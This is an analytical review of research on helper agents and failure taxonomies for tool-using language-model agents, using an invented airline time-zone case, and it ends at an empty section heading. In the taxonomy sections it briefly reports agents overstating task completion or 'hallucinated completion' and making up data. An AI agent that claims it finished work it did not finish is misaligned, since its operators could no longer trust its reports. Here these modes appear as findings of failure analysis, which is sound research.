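# Can a fixed pool of specialist agents cover the failures of tool-using AI systems, and what would creating new ones automatically require?

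## Tool-using agents and specialist helpers

A tool-using agent is a language model that calls external functions in a loop, reading what they return, until it finishes a task. Companies use these agents for customer support, software engineering and data analysis. The agents still make mistakes, and one common remedy is to give the main model specialist agents, or helpers. Each helper is a model call or small agent with one narrow job, such as extracting the rules that apply to a request from a long policy document. People normally build a system's pool of helpers before the system runs, when nobody knows for certain which failures will occur. It is therefore unclear how many of those failures a fixed pool can cover, and what a system would need to create a missing helper on its own.

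### One run of an agent

Take an airline's customer-service agent. Before any conversation starts, the developers give the model a policy (which fares allow changes, when customers get money back, what the agent must confirm first) and a list of tools. The tools let it fetch a booking, search for flights, change a ticket and issue a refund. A customer writes that she wants to move to a cheaper flight and have the difference back. The run then goes roughly like this:

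1. The model reads the policy, the tool list and her message. It can produce either text for the customer or a structured request to run a tool. It lacks a booking reference, so it asks for one.
2. She supplies the reference, and the model writes a call to the lookup tool. The model cannot touch the booking system itself. Ordinary code around it executes the call and adds the result to the conversation.
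3. The model reads the fare class, the price paid and the payment method, and compares them with the policy. Suppose this fare allows changes and the policy sends refunds to the original card.
4. It searches for flights, offers her a cheaper one, states the difference in price and asks her to confirm.
5. She agrees. The model calls the tool that changes the ticket and then the tool that issues the refund. These two calls alter the airline's database.
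6. The model tells her what it has done, and the loop ends.

The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and outcome. An early mistake tends to affect later steps. If the model misreads the fare class in step 3, it can carry out every later step correctly and still give the customer a refund that the policy forbids. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated customer service for all the models they tested.

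The harness is everything in this set-up except the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines this as agent = model + harness, and traces seven subsystems through the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. The subsystems are the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, orchestration and the means of adding extensions. The smallest agent has about 100 lines of code, one tool and no orchestration. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also includes in the harness the prompts, the choice of model and the rules that send a subtask to one model or another. A developer can change any of this without retraining the model, which is why helpers are built into the harness.

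### How researchers score agents

Testing an unproven agent on real customers is slow and risky, so researchers simulate the customers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes how these tests are usually built. Each domain, such as an airline or a shop, has its own tools, database and policy. Each task adds a scenario for the customer, a starting state for the database and a description of what the agent should do. A second language model plays the customer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench (tau-bench), launched in 2024 with airline and retail domains. After the conversation, the grader compares the database with the correct final state. The agent passes if, for example, the ticket is on the right flight and the refund is correct, regardless of how well it writes.

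This makes the test objective, but only as good as its answer key. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes a case from τ²-bench, a successor, in which a customer with a Basic Economy ticket wants a different flight. The policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the expected answer was a refusal. The model instead proposed upgrading the cabin, which the policy allowed on every ticket, and then changing the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure because its designers had not thought of it. Other answer keys are plainly wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and they ran their own tests on the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for those 26 tasks gives examples of the errors, including answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids the agent to cancel.

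A single run also says little about an agent that will handle the same request thousands of times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Hence the measure pass^k: the chance that all k of k repeated runs at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It rises with k, while pass^k falls.) If an agent succeeds at task t with probability p_t, and there are T tasks, then

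pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_T^k) / T

If one agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, and a second agent solves each of the ten 80% of the time, both have a pass^1 of 80%. At k = 5, the first agent still scores 80%, while the second drops to 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The drop from pass^1 to pass^5 is a clue to what kind of failures an agent has. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for several open-source models on τ-bench. One of the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass^1 of 32% and a pass^5 of 26% on the airline tasks when it wrote out its reasoning before each action. If every task had had the same 32% chance of success, pass^5 would have been about 0.3%. Instead, the model solved roughly a quarter of the tasks in all five runs and succeeded in only about one run in twelve on the rest. Failures this regular probably have causes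 that somebody could find and repair, although a few may come from faulty answer keys, which changing the agent would not fix.

Stronger models score far higher. In March 2026, the company Sierra released *𝜏³-Bench*, a corrected and extended version of the benchmark, and reported that text agents with reasoning scored about 85%. Stronger models' results still vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and found that 24 months of new releases had brought only small gains in reliability. Two agents on the Princeton page have similar accuracy, 78.5% and 80.8%, but their repeatability scores are 0.50 and 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that each task either always succeeds or always fails.

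### Why developers add helpers

Saeidi and colleagues work with models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own machines when cost or privacy rules out a larger one. These models have trouble with long conversations because the policy comes at the start, and they tend to lose track of its rules as messages and tool results accumulate. Retraining could help, but good examples of long, branching conversations are expensive to collect, and general training on correct behaviour rarely targets a particular model's mistakes.

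*FAMA* uses a pool of six helpers. One extracts the policy rules relevant to the request, one suggests which tool to use, one rewrites cluttered tool output, one plans, one verifies decisions, and a memory module keeps track of what the user has said. The helpers add text to what the main model reads before it makes its next decision, but they do not act on the booking system themselves.

How much any one helper can add depends on why the agent fails. Sierra's release gives a rough idea of the limits. In its banking tasks, the agent must find the right procedure among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model tested at the time, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, success rose to 40%. Even with a perfect document-finding helper, the agent would have failed most of the tasks for other reasons.

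Once there are several helpers, some component has to decide which of them run, in what order and with what information. That component is the orchestrator. (The word has other uses. Barbaste and colleagues keep it for a layer that coordinates whole harnesses from above, and in *FAMA* the "orchestrator agent" identifies the cause of a failure while a separate "mitigation agent" picks the helpers.)

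The simplest policy for an orchestrator is to run every helper every time. IRMA, an earlier framework from an overlapping group of researchers, does this. This policy needs no diagnosis, but each helper takes time and adds text to the input of a model that already struggles with long inputs. With one mid-sized model, Saeidi and colleagues measured a token overhead of 50% on retail tasks and 58% on airline tasks.

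An orchestrator can instead examine a given model's failures and activate only the helpers that seem relevant to them, as FAMA does. This uses less text and allows the selection to vary by model, but the orchestrator can still choose only from helpers that somebody has already built.

A system might create a new helper by combining tools and models it already has with new instructions, or by writing new code. Either way, the designers cannot test the helper before they approve the system, because it does not exist yet.

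### A failure that nobody planned for

The running example throughout is an invented case. An airline's booking system has always returned departure times in local time, as plain text with no time zone, such as "2026-11-13 18:30". One night the engineers who maintain it migrate the database, and from then on the same field holds the time in UTC, the international reference for local times. The field's name and format stay the same, and nobody tells the people who look after the agent about the change.

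The next morning a customer asks to move her trip from Los Angeles to Denver to Friday, 13 November. She has a meeting and cannot leave before five in the afternoon. Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC in November, so the three flights that day look like this:

| Flight | Real departure in Los Angeles | Time the booking system returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Friday 10:15 | 2026-11-13 18:15 |
| B | Friday 13:40 | 2026-11-13 21:40 |
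| C | Friday 18:30 | 2026-11-14 02:30 |

The agent looks for a Friday departure after 17:00 and finds two. It offers her the earlier one, "18:15", and she accepts. The agent checks the fare rules and calls the change tool with a real flight number and a valid date, and the booking system confirms the change. Her new ticket is for flight A, which leaves in the middle of her meeting. Flight C, the only one that suited her, was listed under Saturday.

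No call returned an error. The fare allowed the change, the flight had a free seat and the customer agreed. If this airline used the same six helpers as *FAMA*, none of them would be responsible for checking whether the meaning of a time had changed. The helper that verifies decisions would compare 18:15 with "after 17:00" and most likely approve, since it would read the same numbers as the main model.

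The case is invented, but its circumstances are ordinary. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents in real use face migrated databases and changed interfaces, while most benchmarks hold the environment fixed. They tested such changes by renaming parameters and altering date formats, and most models handled them well. But those changes altered only how the data looked, whereas the switch to UTC changes what the data means without changing how it looks. Good results on their test are therefore weak evidence that a model would handle the switch.

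A benchmark with a task like this one would catch the mistake, because its answer key would list flight C. The airline has no answer key, so it may not discover the mistake until the customer arrives at the airport at five o'clock.

### The question

Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that FAMA chooses from "a predefined pool of specialized agents", so the pool's coverage limits what it can achieve. It may do little about failures that the existing helpers do not capture well. They stress that developers can add new helpers without modifying the selection mechanism, but they leave "the automatic discovery or synthesis of such agents" to future work.

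A programmer who knew about the switch to UTC could write the airline's missing helper, a time converter, in a few minutes. Without that programmer, the system would first have to detect that bookings are going wrong even though every call succeeds, then trace the problem to one field in one tool's output. Before customers depend on the converter, the system would also have to show that it does no damage elsewhere. If the tool that fetches existing bookings still returns local time, for example, a converter that shifts every time value would spoil bookings that the agent handles correctly today. Something must also keep the converter from getting permission to change tickets, which it doesn't need to convert times.

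## Choosing helpers from a fixed pool

FAMA's pool grew out of IRMA, an earlier framework that runs all its helpers every time. IRMA was itself based on a review of failed conversations. For *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) had evaluators read GPT-4o's runs on τ-bench, up to five per task. In long conversations, the agent forgot parts of the customer's first request, lost track of policy rules and mixed up tools with similar names. Prompt engineers then rewrote the customers' messages by hand to add the relevant rules and tools. The agent completed the task in most of these cases, and IRMA automates the rewriting.

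### IRMA: every helper, every time

IRMA has three helpers. A memory module, which is ordinary code, stores the customer's messages and repeats them to the main model. A constraints agent writes a short checklist of the policy rules relevant to the request. A tool agent lists a few suitable tools with a one-line reason for each. The main model receives all this text before it acts, along with a prompt to ask for missing information before calling a tool.

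Mishra and colleagues compared IRMA with two plain agents, one using function calling, where the model issues tool calls through its built-in interface, and one using ReAct, where it writes out its reasoning before each action. With GPT-4o as the main model, IRMA helped consistency (pass^5) more than average success (pass^1). On the 50 airline tasks, its pass^1 was 45.2%, against 42.4% for function calling, and its pass^5 was 30%, against 20%. On the retail tasks, its pass^1 was slightly lower than function calling's (58.3% against 60.5%), but its pass^5 was higher (37% against 26%). The headline lead over function calling, 12.7 points of pass^5, excludes tasks that had faulty answer keys or simulated customers who strayed from their scripts. On the full set, the lead is a little over 10 points.

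The helpers' effects do not simply add up. On the airline tasks, the constraints agent alone gave a pass^1 of 41.6% and the tool agent alone 42.4%, but the two together gave 38.0%. Adding memory to the pair raised the figure to 45.2%. Each figure comes from 250 runs, so a drop of four points could easily be chance. The differences in pass^5 are less likely to be due to chance. Any one helper alone scored 10% to 16%, below plain function calling, while all three together scored 30%.

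### FAMA: diagnosis before selection

FAMA (April 2026) keeps IRMA's three helpers, adds three more, and tries to work out which of them a given model needs. Each one contributes a different kind of text to the main model's input:

| Helper | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Memory | The customer's last *k* requests |
| Domain constraints extractor | A checklist of the policy rules relevant to the request |
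| Tool suggestion agent | A short list of suitable tools |
| Tool output reformulator | A tidier version of what a tool returned |
| Planner | A numbered list of steps |
| Verifier | A verdict on the latest action ("pass" or "recheck"), with a suggested fix |

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. The main model attempts every task without helpers, and the benchmark's grader marks each run as a success or a failure.
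2. Four analysts, each a separate model call, read the full trajectory of every failed run. Each analyst looks for one category of error, working from a list of four to six typical causes, and writes a verdict with its reasons.
3. An orchestrator agent reads the four verdicts together with the trajectory and names the main cause of the failure, or several causes. Because it has the whole run in front of it, it can discount an early mistake that the agent later corrected.
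4. A mitigation agent receives the named cause and a description of each helper, and recommends a small set of helpers that should fix the problem.
5. The recommendations from all the failed tasks together determine the final set, and the main model runs again with only those helpers.

The four error categories are:

- **Domain policy violation.** The agent does something the policy forbids, skips a required step or makes up data.
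- **Incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs.** The tool returned the right information, but the agent miscounts the items, picks the wrong one or copies the wrong price or date.
- **Contextual misinterpretation and hallucination.** The agent follows the customer's words and misses the intent, for example by processing a return when the customer wants an exchange.
- **Incomplete fulfilment or early stopping.** The agent handles only part of the request, or gives up at the first difficulty.

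Saeidi and colleagues' pseudocode selects a set of helpers for each failed task. Their scores, however, come from using one set for each combination of main model and domain, so a customer with an unusual problem would get the same helpers as every other customer in that domain.

The final sets of helpers are also very similar. On τ-bench the pool had four helpers, because Saeidi and colleagues used the planner and verifier only on ACEBench, where the basic agent can call tools but cannot write free text. Seven of the eight final sets on τ-bench consist of memory and the constraints extractor, and the eighth has only memory. No final set on any benchmark includes the tool suggestion agent or the tool output reformulator.

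### Scores on three benchmarks

The four main models all come from the Qwen family, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The pass^1 scores on τ-bench, in per cent, were as follows:

| Domain | Main model | ReAct | Function calling | IRMA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 37.6 |
| Airline | Qwen3-14B | 18.4 | 14.0 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
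| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 30.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Airline | Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Retail | Qwen3-4B | 17.2 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Retail | Qwen3-14B | 25.2 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 37.9 |
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 38.0 | 35.0 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Retail | Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5 | 19.7 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Saeidi and colleagues report that FAMA beats ReAct, function calling and IRMA by an average of 4.63, 11.57 and 5.27 points in Airline, and by 5.30, 8.96 and 6.15 points in Retail. These appear to be averages over the five measures from pass^1 to pass^5, although the 6.15 figure should then be about 7.7. On pass^1 alone, FAMA leads by 6.3, 14.0 and 3.3 points in Airline, and by 8.3, 11.3 and 8.5 points in Retail.

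The averages combine very different results for different models. Most of FAMA's airline lead over ReAct comes from Qwen3-14B, which doubled its score. Qwen3-32B did worse on airline tasks with FAMA than with ReAct, 26.8% against 30.4%, although its pass^5 rose from 14% to 18%. For Qwen3-14B on airline tasks, FAMA and IRMA were about level on pass^1, but IRMA was ahead on every stricter measure. For the 72B model on retail tasks, pass^1 barely changed, but pass^5 rose from 21% to 27%.

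τ-trait is a variant of τ-bench whose simulated customers have different personalities. Saeidi and colleagues used its telehealth and telecom domains, which have 20 and 18 tasks. FAMA had the best pass^1 in four of the eight combinations of model and domain. ReAct won two of the others, and function calling and IRMA one each. Most of these gaps are small, and with so few tasks it is hard to tell them from noise. FAMA's clearest advantage is in consistency: with the 72B model in telecom, its pass^5 was 39%, and the best alternative reached 27%.

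The largest gain in the paper, 27 percentage points, was on ACEBench, a test of everyday tool use such as sending messages and ordering food. Saeidi and colleagues used 30 of the benchmark's tasks, and adding a planner raised the number the 72B model solved from 7 (23.3%) to 15 (50.0%). By contrast, Qwen3-32B running as ACEBench's basic agent solved 7 tasks both with and without helpers.

One ACEBench conversation illustrates what the planner and verifier do. A user wants to send Frank a message, but the tool returns the error "sender or receiver does not exist". The basic agent, which has entered "user" as the sender's name, asks only about the recipient and makes no progress as the user offers Frank's phone number and email address. With the two helpers, the agent asks for both names, learns that the sender is called Grace and sends the message. It is unclear how much the verifier helps,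 though, because the agent asks the crucial question before the verifier recommends it.

### The cost of the extra text

Saeidi and colleagues measured costs with Qwen3-32B, counting the tokens (word fragments) that the main model and its helpers wrote:

| Method | Airline tokens | Airline seconds | Retail tokens | Retail seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,149 | 60 | 1,131 | 49 |
| FAMA | 2,617 | 91 | 2,440 | 57 |
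| IRMA | 3,511 | 150 | 3,980 | 112 |
| ReAct with the model's thinking mode on | 5,730 | 221 | 4,623 | 190 |

IRMA's overheads of 50% and 58% are its helpers' share of all this text. (By the token counts, the lower figure is for Airline and the higher one for Retail, the reverse of the paper's running text.) For FAMA the share is about 30%, but FAMA still more than doubles the amount of text per task, partly because the main model also writes more when it has helpers. The table doesn't include diagnosis, which takes at least six model calls for every failed run. A company would run the diagnosis once per model and domain, as long as the failures stayed the same.

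### When more helpers do harm

The clearest case of helpers making an agent worse is Qwen3-32B on retail tasks. Without helpers, it solved 38.0% of the tasks under ReAct and 35.0% under function calling, compared with 26.9% with all of IRMA's helpers. IRMA scored below the better of the two agents without helpers in five of the eight rows of the τ-bench table. Saeidi and colleagues blame the amount of added text, which is plausible. But IRMA as published also has its own prompt, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the helpers.

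In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a cleaner test on different tasks, trying all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent (planning, tool access, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions that require several facts, tool access alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, while all five additions together scored 0.177. On school mathematics, the best combination used three additions and solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for all five. In every setting, some smaller set did at least as well as the full one. A control with prompts of matched length suggested that prompt length alone was not the cause.

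Liu's additions are instructions in one model's prompt, whereas most of FAMA's helpers are separate model calls, so the effect sizes may not apply to FAMA. Liu's results are still relevant to how FAMA combines helpers. The mitigation agent picks helpers for each cause of failure, and FAMA then merges the picks, which assumes that helpers chosen for different problems work well together. A simple model that gave each addition one constant effect predicted most of Liu's results, which supports that assumption. But some additions were harmful in one combination and useful in another, much as IRMA's constraints and tool agents performed better when combined with memory.

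The penalty also depends on how strong the main model is. In Liu's experiments, the best combination beat the full set by 32% with the 8B model and by 19% with a 70B model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference disappeared, and everything beyond tool access added almost nothing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for teams of agents that share the work, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Across 260 configurations, the effect of using several agents instead of one ranged from an 80.8% gain on financial analysis that splits easily into parts to a 70.0% loss on step-by-step planning. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, and coordination overhead hurt performance more on tasks with many tools. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

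Every plain agent in FAMA's τ-bench table scored below that line. The best text agents scored about 85% in Sierra's March 2026 release, and nobody has shown that FAMA's helpers would improve them. A small hint that they would not comes from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which sorts the 11 failures that GPT-5-mini had in one trial on τ²-bench. Only one came from a cluttered conversation history. In four, the agent never tried the right fix, and a reminder of the rules and the customer's requests seems unlikely to change that.

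### How much the diagnosis contributes

FAMA combines several changes, and the experiments do not separate them well. One is access to a larger model, since Qwen2.5-72B runs the helpers even when the main agent has 4 billion parameters, while ReAct and function calling get no such help. In Retail, the 72B model working alone with ReAct solved 43.5% of the tasks, while the 4B model with 72B helpers solved 34.6%, so a company that can run the larger model might do better to make it the main agent. In Airline, however, the 72B model alone solved 24.4% and the 4B model with helpers solved 37.6%, so the larger model's own skill does not fully explain the results. Mishra and colleagues did test IRMA with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as both main agent and helpers. Its pass^1 on airline tasks was 20.8%, below the 23.6% of function calling, though its pass^5 was 6% against 2%.

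IRMA is the fairer comparison because its helpers used the same 72B model. FAMA could beat it because it diagnoses failures or because it runs fewer helpers. The chosen sets are so similar that a developer who gave every model memory and the constraints extractor would have built nearly the same systems without any diagnosis. Saeidi and colleagues report no such fixed baseline and no random choice of helpers. They tried three other combinations with Qwen3-14B, and all three scored lower. But all three included the tool output reformulator, so the lower scores may reflect that helper more than the quality of the selection. They also found that part of a recommended set sometimes did as well as or better than the whole set.

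In an appendix, Saeidi and colleagues compare FAMA with self-reflection, a generic method in which the agent critiques and revises its own work without a list of failure causes. Self-reflection achieved some of FAMA's gain for Qwen3-4B in Retail, raising pass^1 from 17.2% under ReAct to 31.3%, compared with 34.6% for FAMA. But it lowered Qwen3-32B's Retail score from 38.0% to 26.7%. FAMA scored higher than self-reflection for all four models in both domains, which is decent evidence that its choice of helpers suits these models better than general self-criticism does.

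The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because diagnosis and scoring use the same tasks and Saeidi and colleagues report no held-out set. This probably matters little for the choice of helpers, since switching a rule extractor on or off gives the agent no information about the answer to any particular task. The length of the memory, *k*, is more of a concern, because they tried several values and reported the best configurations. On 50 tasks, the best of several noisy scores will look like an improvement even if *k* makes no difference.

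The appendix also reports results with "frontier models", GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, but these models only diagnose failures and recommend helpers. Both identified policy violations and misinterpretation as the dominant problems, and both mostly recommended memory and the constraints extractor. The selection is therefore stable when the judge changes, but both judges could be making the same mistakes, since they come from OpenAI and worked from the same list of causes.

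Finally, no experiment tests FAMA on a failure outside its four categories, even though its predecessor had already described one. Mishra and colleagues' error list includes mistakes by the simulated customer, such as asking for a "cheaper" product when the script says "cheapest". FAMA has no analyst for these mistakes or for faulty answer keys, which affect many of the original airline tasks. Its analysts presumably assign such failures to one of the four categories or find nothing. Saeidi and colleagues did not test how well adding a category or a helper by hand works.

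The switch to UTC in the booking system shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the airline somehow learns that the customer's run failed and gives FAMA the trajectory. The retrieval analyst checks whether the agent misread a tool's output, and finds that it copied "18:15" correctly. The policy analyst finds no broken rule. The misinterpretation analyst's list of causes includes an action that "doesn't match what the user actually wanted", which fits. The orchestrator would quite likely settle on misinterpretation, and the mitigation agent might then recommend memory. On the next run, the agent would be reminded that the customer wants to leave after five, and would offer her the 18:15 flight again.

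### Fixed repairs during a run

FAMA reads old failures and changes the set-up for later runs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that instead tries to repair a run while it is still going. It monitors each tool call, assigns any problem to one of eight classes, tries a repair listed for that class and checks the result. If a tool times out, the orchestrator waits and tries again, or switches to an equivalent tool. If the arguments of a call are malformed, it repairs them. It searches again when information is outdated, and checks a third source when two conflict. A budget limits the number of attempts, after which the orchestrator returns a partial answer, hands over to a person or stops.

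Suresh Babu and Agrawal define "self-healing" as recovery limited to predefined failure classes and recovery actions, so the pool here is also fixed, but it consists of repairs instead of helpers.

The orchestrator was tested against four other methods on 100 synthetic tasks, with faults injected at different rates, for 9,000 runs in total. It completed 98.8% of its runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying, 93.8% for replanning from scratch, and 70.1% for a fixed workflow with no recovery. When faults were frequent, its lead over retrying grew, with success rates of 97.3% and 86.7%. The advantage seems to come from matching the repair to the fault. When each method had only one recovery attempt, the orchestrator succeeded in 94.0% of runs, against 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. In a separate test, removing the component that classifies faults lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

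Among runs with at least one injected fault, the orchestrator recovered from every case of outdated or contradictory information, but from only 79.3% of timeouts and 75.3% of cases where a tool was unavailable.

These numbers come from very favourable conditions. Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the table of repairs, and their main experiment simulated the model's behaviour. When they used a live model, all three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so that test cannot rank them.

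*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark that disrupts agents' tools, provides better evidence that a correct diagnosis helps live models. After a first failed call, the five models tested tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases. Telling them what was wrong with the tools recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy they had lost. The diagnosis came from experimenters who had caused the faults and therefore knew what they were.

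Suresh Babu and Agrawal also tested faults that raise no error, where a tool returns a wrong but plausible answer. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the airline's UTC problem. Without a verifier, the orchestrator returned a wrong result unnoticed in 17.6% of runs, slightly more often than plain retrying did. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero, but the verifier checked each result against the benchmark's own success criteria for that task. At the airline, a verifier would have only the 18:15 departure time that the booking system gave for flight A.

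## What counts as a failure mode, and whether a list can be complete

FAMA picks helpers according to the cause of a failure, so a gap in its list of causes leads to a wrong pick. The word "failure" can mean several things, though, and a list that mixes them is hard to use. The airline's switch to UTC looks different at each level:

| Level | The UTC case |
|---|---|
| Failed run | The conversation in which the agent moved the customer to flight A |
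| Symptom | A ticket for 10:15, when she had asked to leave after 17:00 |
| Cause | The booking system began returning UTC, and the agent read it as local time |
| Failure mode | A tool's output changes its meaning but keeps its name and format |

A failure mode is a class of failures with a common cause. One example is the class of failures caused by a data field changing units without a new label, as when a price field switches from dollars to euros. Designers care about the class because it includes failures that have not happened yet.

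Symptoms are a poor guide to causes. An agent that forgot the five o'clock limit could also have booked flight A, and it would need a different repair. The switch to UTC also has other symptoms, since the agent would tell a customer who wants to leave mid-morning that there are no such flights. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that a single faulty step can cascade into the symptoms people eventually see. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, applies the label "error propagation" to any failure that follows from an earlier failed action on the same puzzle.

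A run can also contain several failure modes. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports on 310 labelled runs in which agents handled IT incidents, with an average of 2.6 modes per run for Gemini-3-Flash. Some modes appear in successful runs too. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A mode found in a failed run is therefore not necessarily the reason it failed, so Cemri, Pan and Stoica separate fatal modes from benign ones.

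### How researchers made the lists

The standard list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a team at UC Berkeley published in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. Six expert annotators studied more than 200 tasks across seven frameworks in which several language-model agents work together, and refined the list until they could apply it consistently. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

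| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
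| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The annotators' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If two annotators agree on a share p_o of the labels, and would agree on a share p_e by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 0.88 is high, but it measures only how consistently people apply the list. Annotators could agree perfectly and still put an unlisted failure under the same wrong heading.

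Accounts of the sample size differ. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports more than 1,600 annotated traces, while *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports more than 200. The larger number probably refers to a later collection labelled mostly by a language model, because the Berkeley team also built an automatic annotator.

The list reflects the sample. Many of the modes concern communication between agents because the systems had several agents, and the traces came from benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. Many of the modes are also closer to symptoms than to causes. For example, an agent may stop too early because it misunderstood the goal or because a tool's output indicated that the job was done, and these causes need different repairs.

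Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, took MAST to a new domain: agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as chillers, from sensor data and maintenance records. GPT-4.1 read 881 trajectories produced with seven models, applied the 14 modes, and could describe up to two further failures per trajectory in its own words. It added one in 185 trajectories and two in 164, which makes 513 descriptions from 349 trajectories, or 40% of the total. A clustering program then sorted the descriptions into six groups by similarity of meaning:

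| New mode | Descriptions | Share of the 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective error recovery | 160 | 31.2% |
| Overstatement of task completion | 122 | 23.8% |
| Extraneous or confusing output formatting | 110 | 21.4% |
| Lack of error handling for tool failure | 53 | 10.3% |
| Failure to incorporate feedback | 41 | 8.0% |
| Invalid action formatting | 27 | 5.3% |

The published percentages are shares of the added descriptions, not of the trajectories. Ineffective error recovery accounts for 160 of the descriptions (31.2%), but even if each came from a different trajectory, it would have occurred in only 18% of the trajectories.

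The number of new modes also depends on the method. Patel and colleagues tried between two and seven clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette score. Each description's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is its average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Six clusters scored best, but the search could not have found more than seven.

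It is also unclear how new these modes are. "Failure to incorporate feedback" is very close to MAST's "ignoring another agent's input", and Patel and colleagues could place all six within MAST's three categories. They do not report having people check whether each description fell outside the 14 modes. In a separate test of how well models score agents' work, GPT-4.1 agreed only moderately with human experts (kappa 0.44). A model explicitly invited to add failures may also add too many, so the 40% may well be too high.

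### Failures in which every tool worked

*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looked at a narrower kind of failure. Its agents answered questions about batches of ultrasonic welds, such as which of eight weld cycles showed the most tool wear. To inspect a cycle, the agent had to load it and then call a tool that read the loaded data. A program calculated the right answer from the outputs of the same tools, so any mistake had to come from how the agent used them. Across six models, scores ranged from 39% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for three Claude models.

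The researchers then replayed 72 attempts step by step and found 15 failures. In ten, the agent never looked at a cycle that decided the answer (incomplete coverage). In four, it had the deciding value but applied the rule wrongly (aggregation). In the last one, it invented arguments for a tool that takes none, and answered despite the error messages.

In nine of these failures, the agent loaded all eight cycles before reading any of them. The tools kept only the last one, and the agent ended up naming the first cycle on the list. Ajenifujah and colleagues classed five of the nine as incomplete coverage and four as aggregation, but one setting, parallel tool calls, had caused failures in both categories. When they later switched it off, so that the agent could make only one call per turn, GPT-4.1 went from 25 correct answers out of 60 to 60 out of 60.

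The audit found no failures on the tools' side, but the test passed any answer that matched the tools' outputs, so it could not have counted a wrong output as a failure. The classifier for surface condition was only 57% accurate on conditions left out of its training. The UTC case would also pass, because flight A is the right answer if the booking system's times are taken at face value. The audit covered only one industrial process, one tool interface and models from two vendors, and GPT-4.1 and its smaller version produced 13 of the 15 failures.

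### What later lists added

Later researchers found more modes by studying other kinds of systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* uses 22 incident reports from an agent system in daily operation and focuses on failures that nobody noticed at the time. These reports are much closer to the airline's situation than a benchmark is. *MAADBench* adds two families to MAST's three, one for agents that lack the ability to do a task and one for propagated errors.

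*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from one another. Some of its failure modes, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Three of MAST's modes, repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets, don't apply to these agents because those modes require a shared process. A new architecture can therefore require both adding modes to an existing list and removing modes from it.

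Companies and engineers have their own lists of failure modes, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* compares several. One has five modes, including failed scheduled jobs and timeouts. Another has six, including infinite loops and "hallucinated completion", and a third has 11. The lists overlap and divide failures up differently, so adding up their entries would not give the number of ways agents fail.

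### Broad categories and long lists

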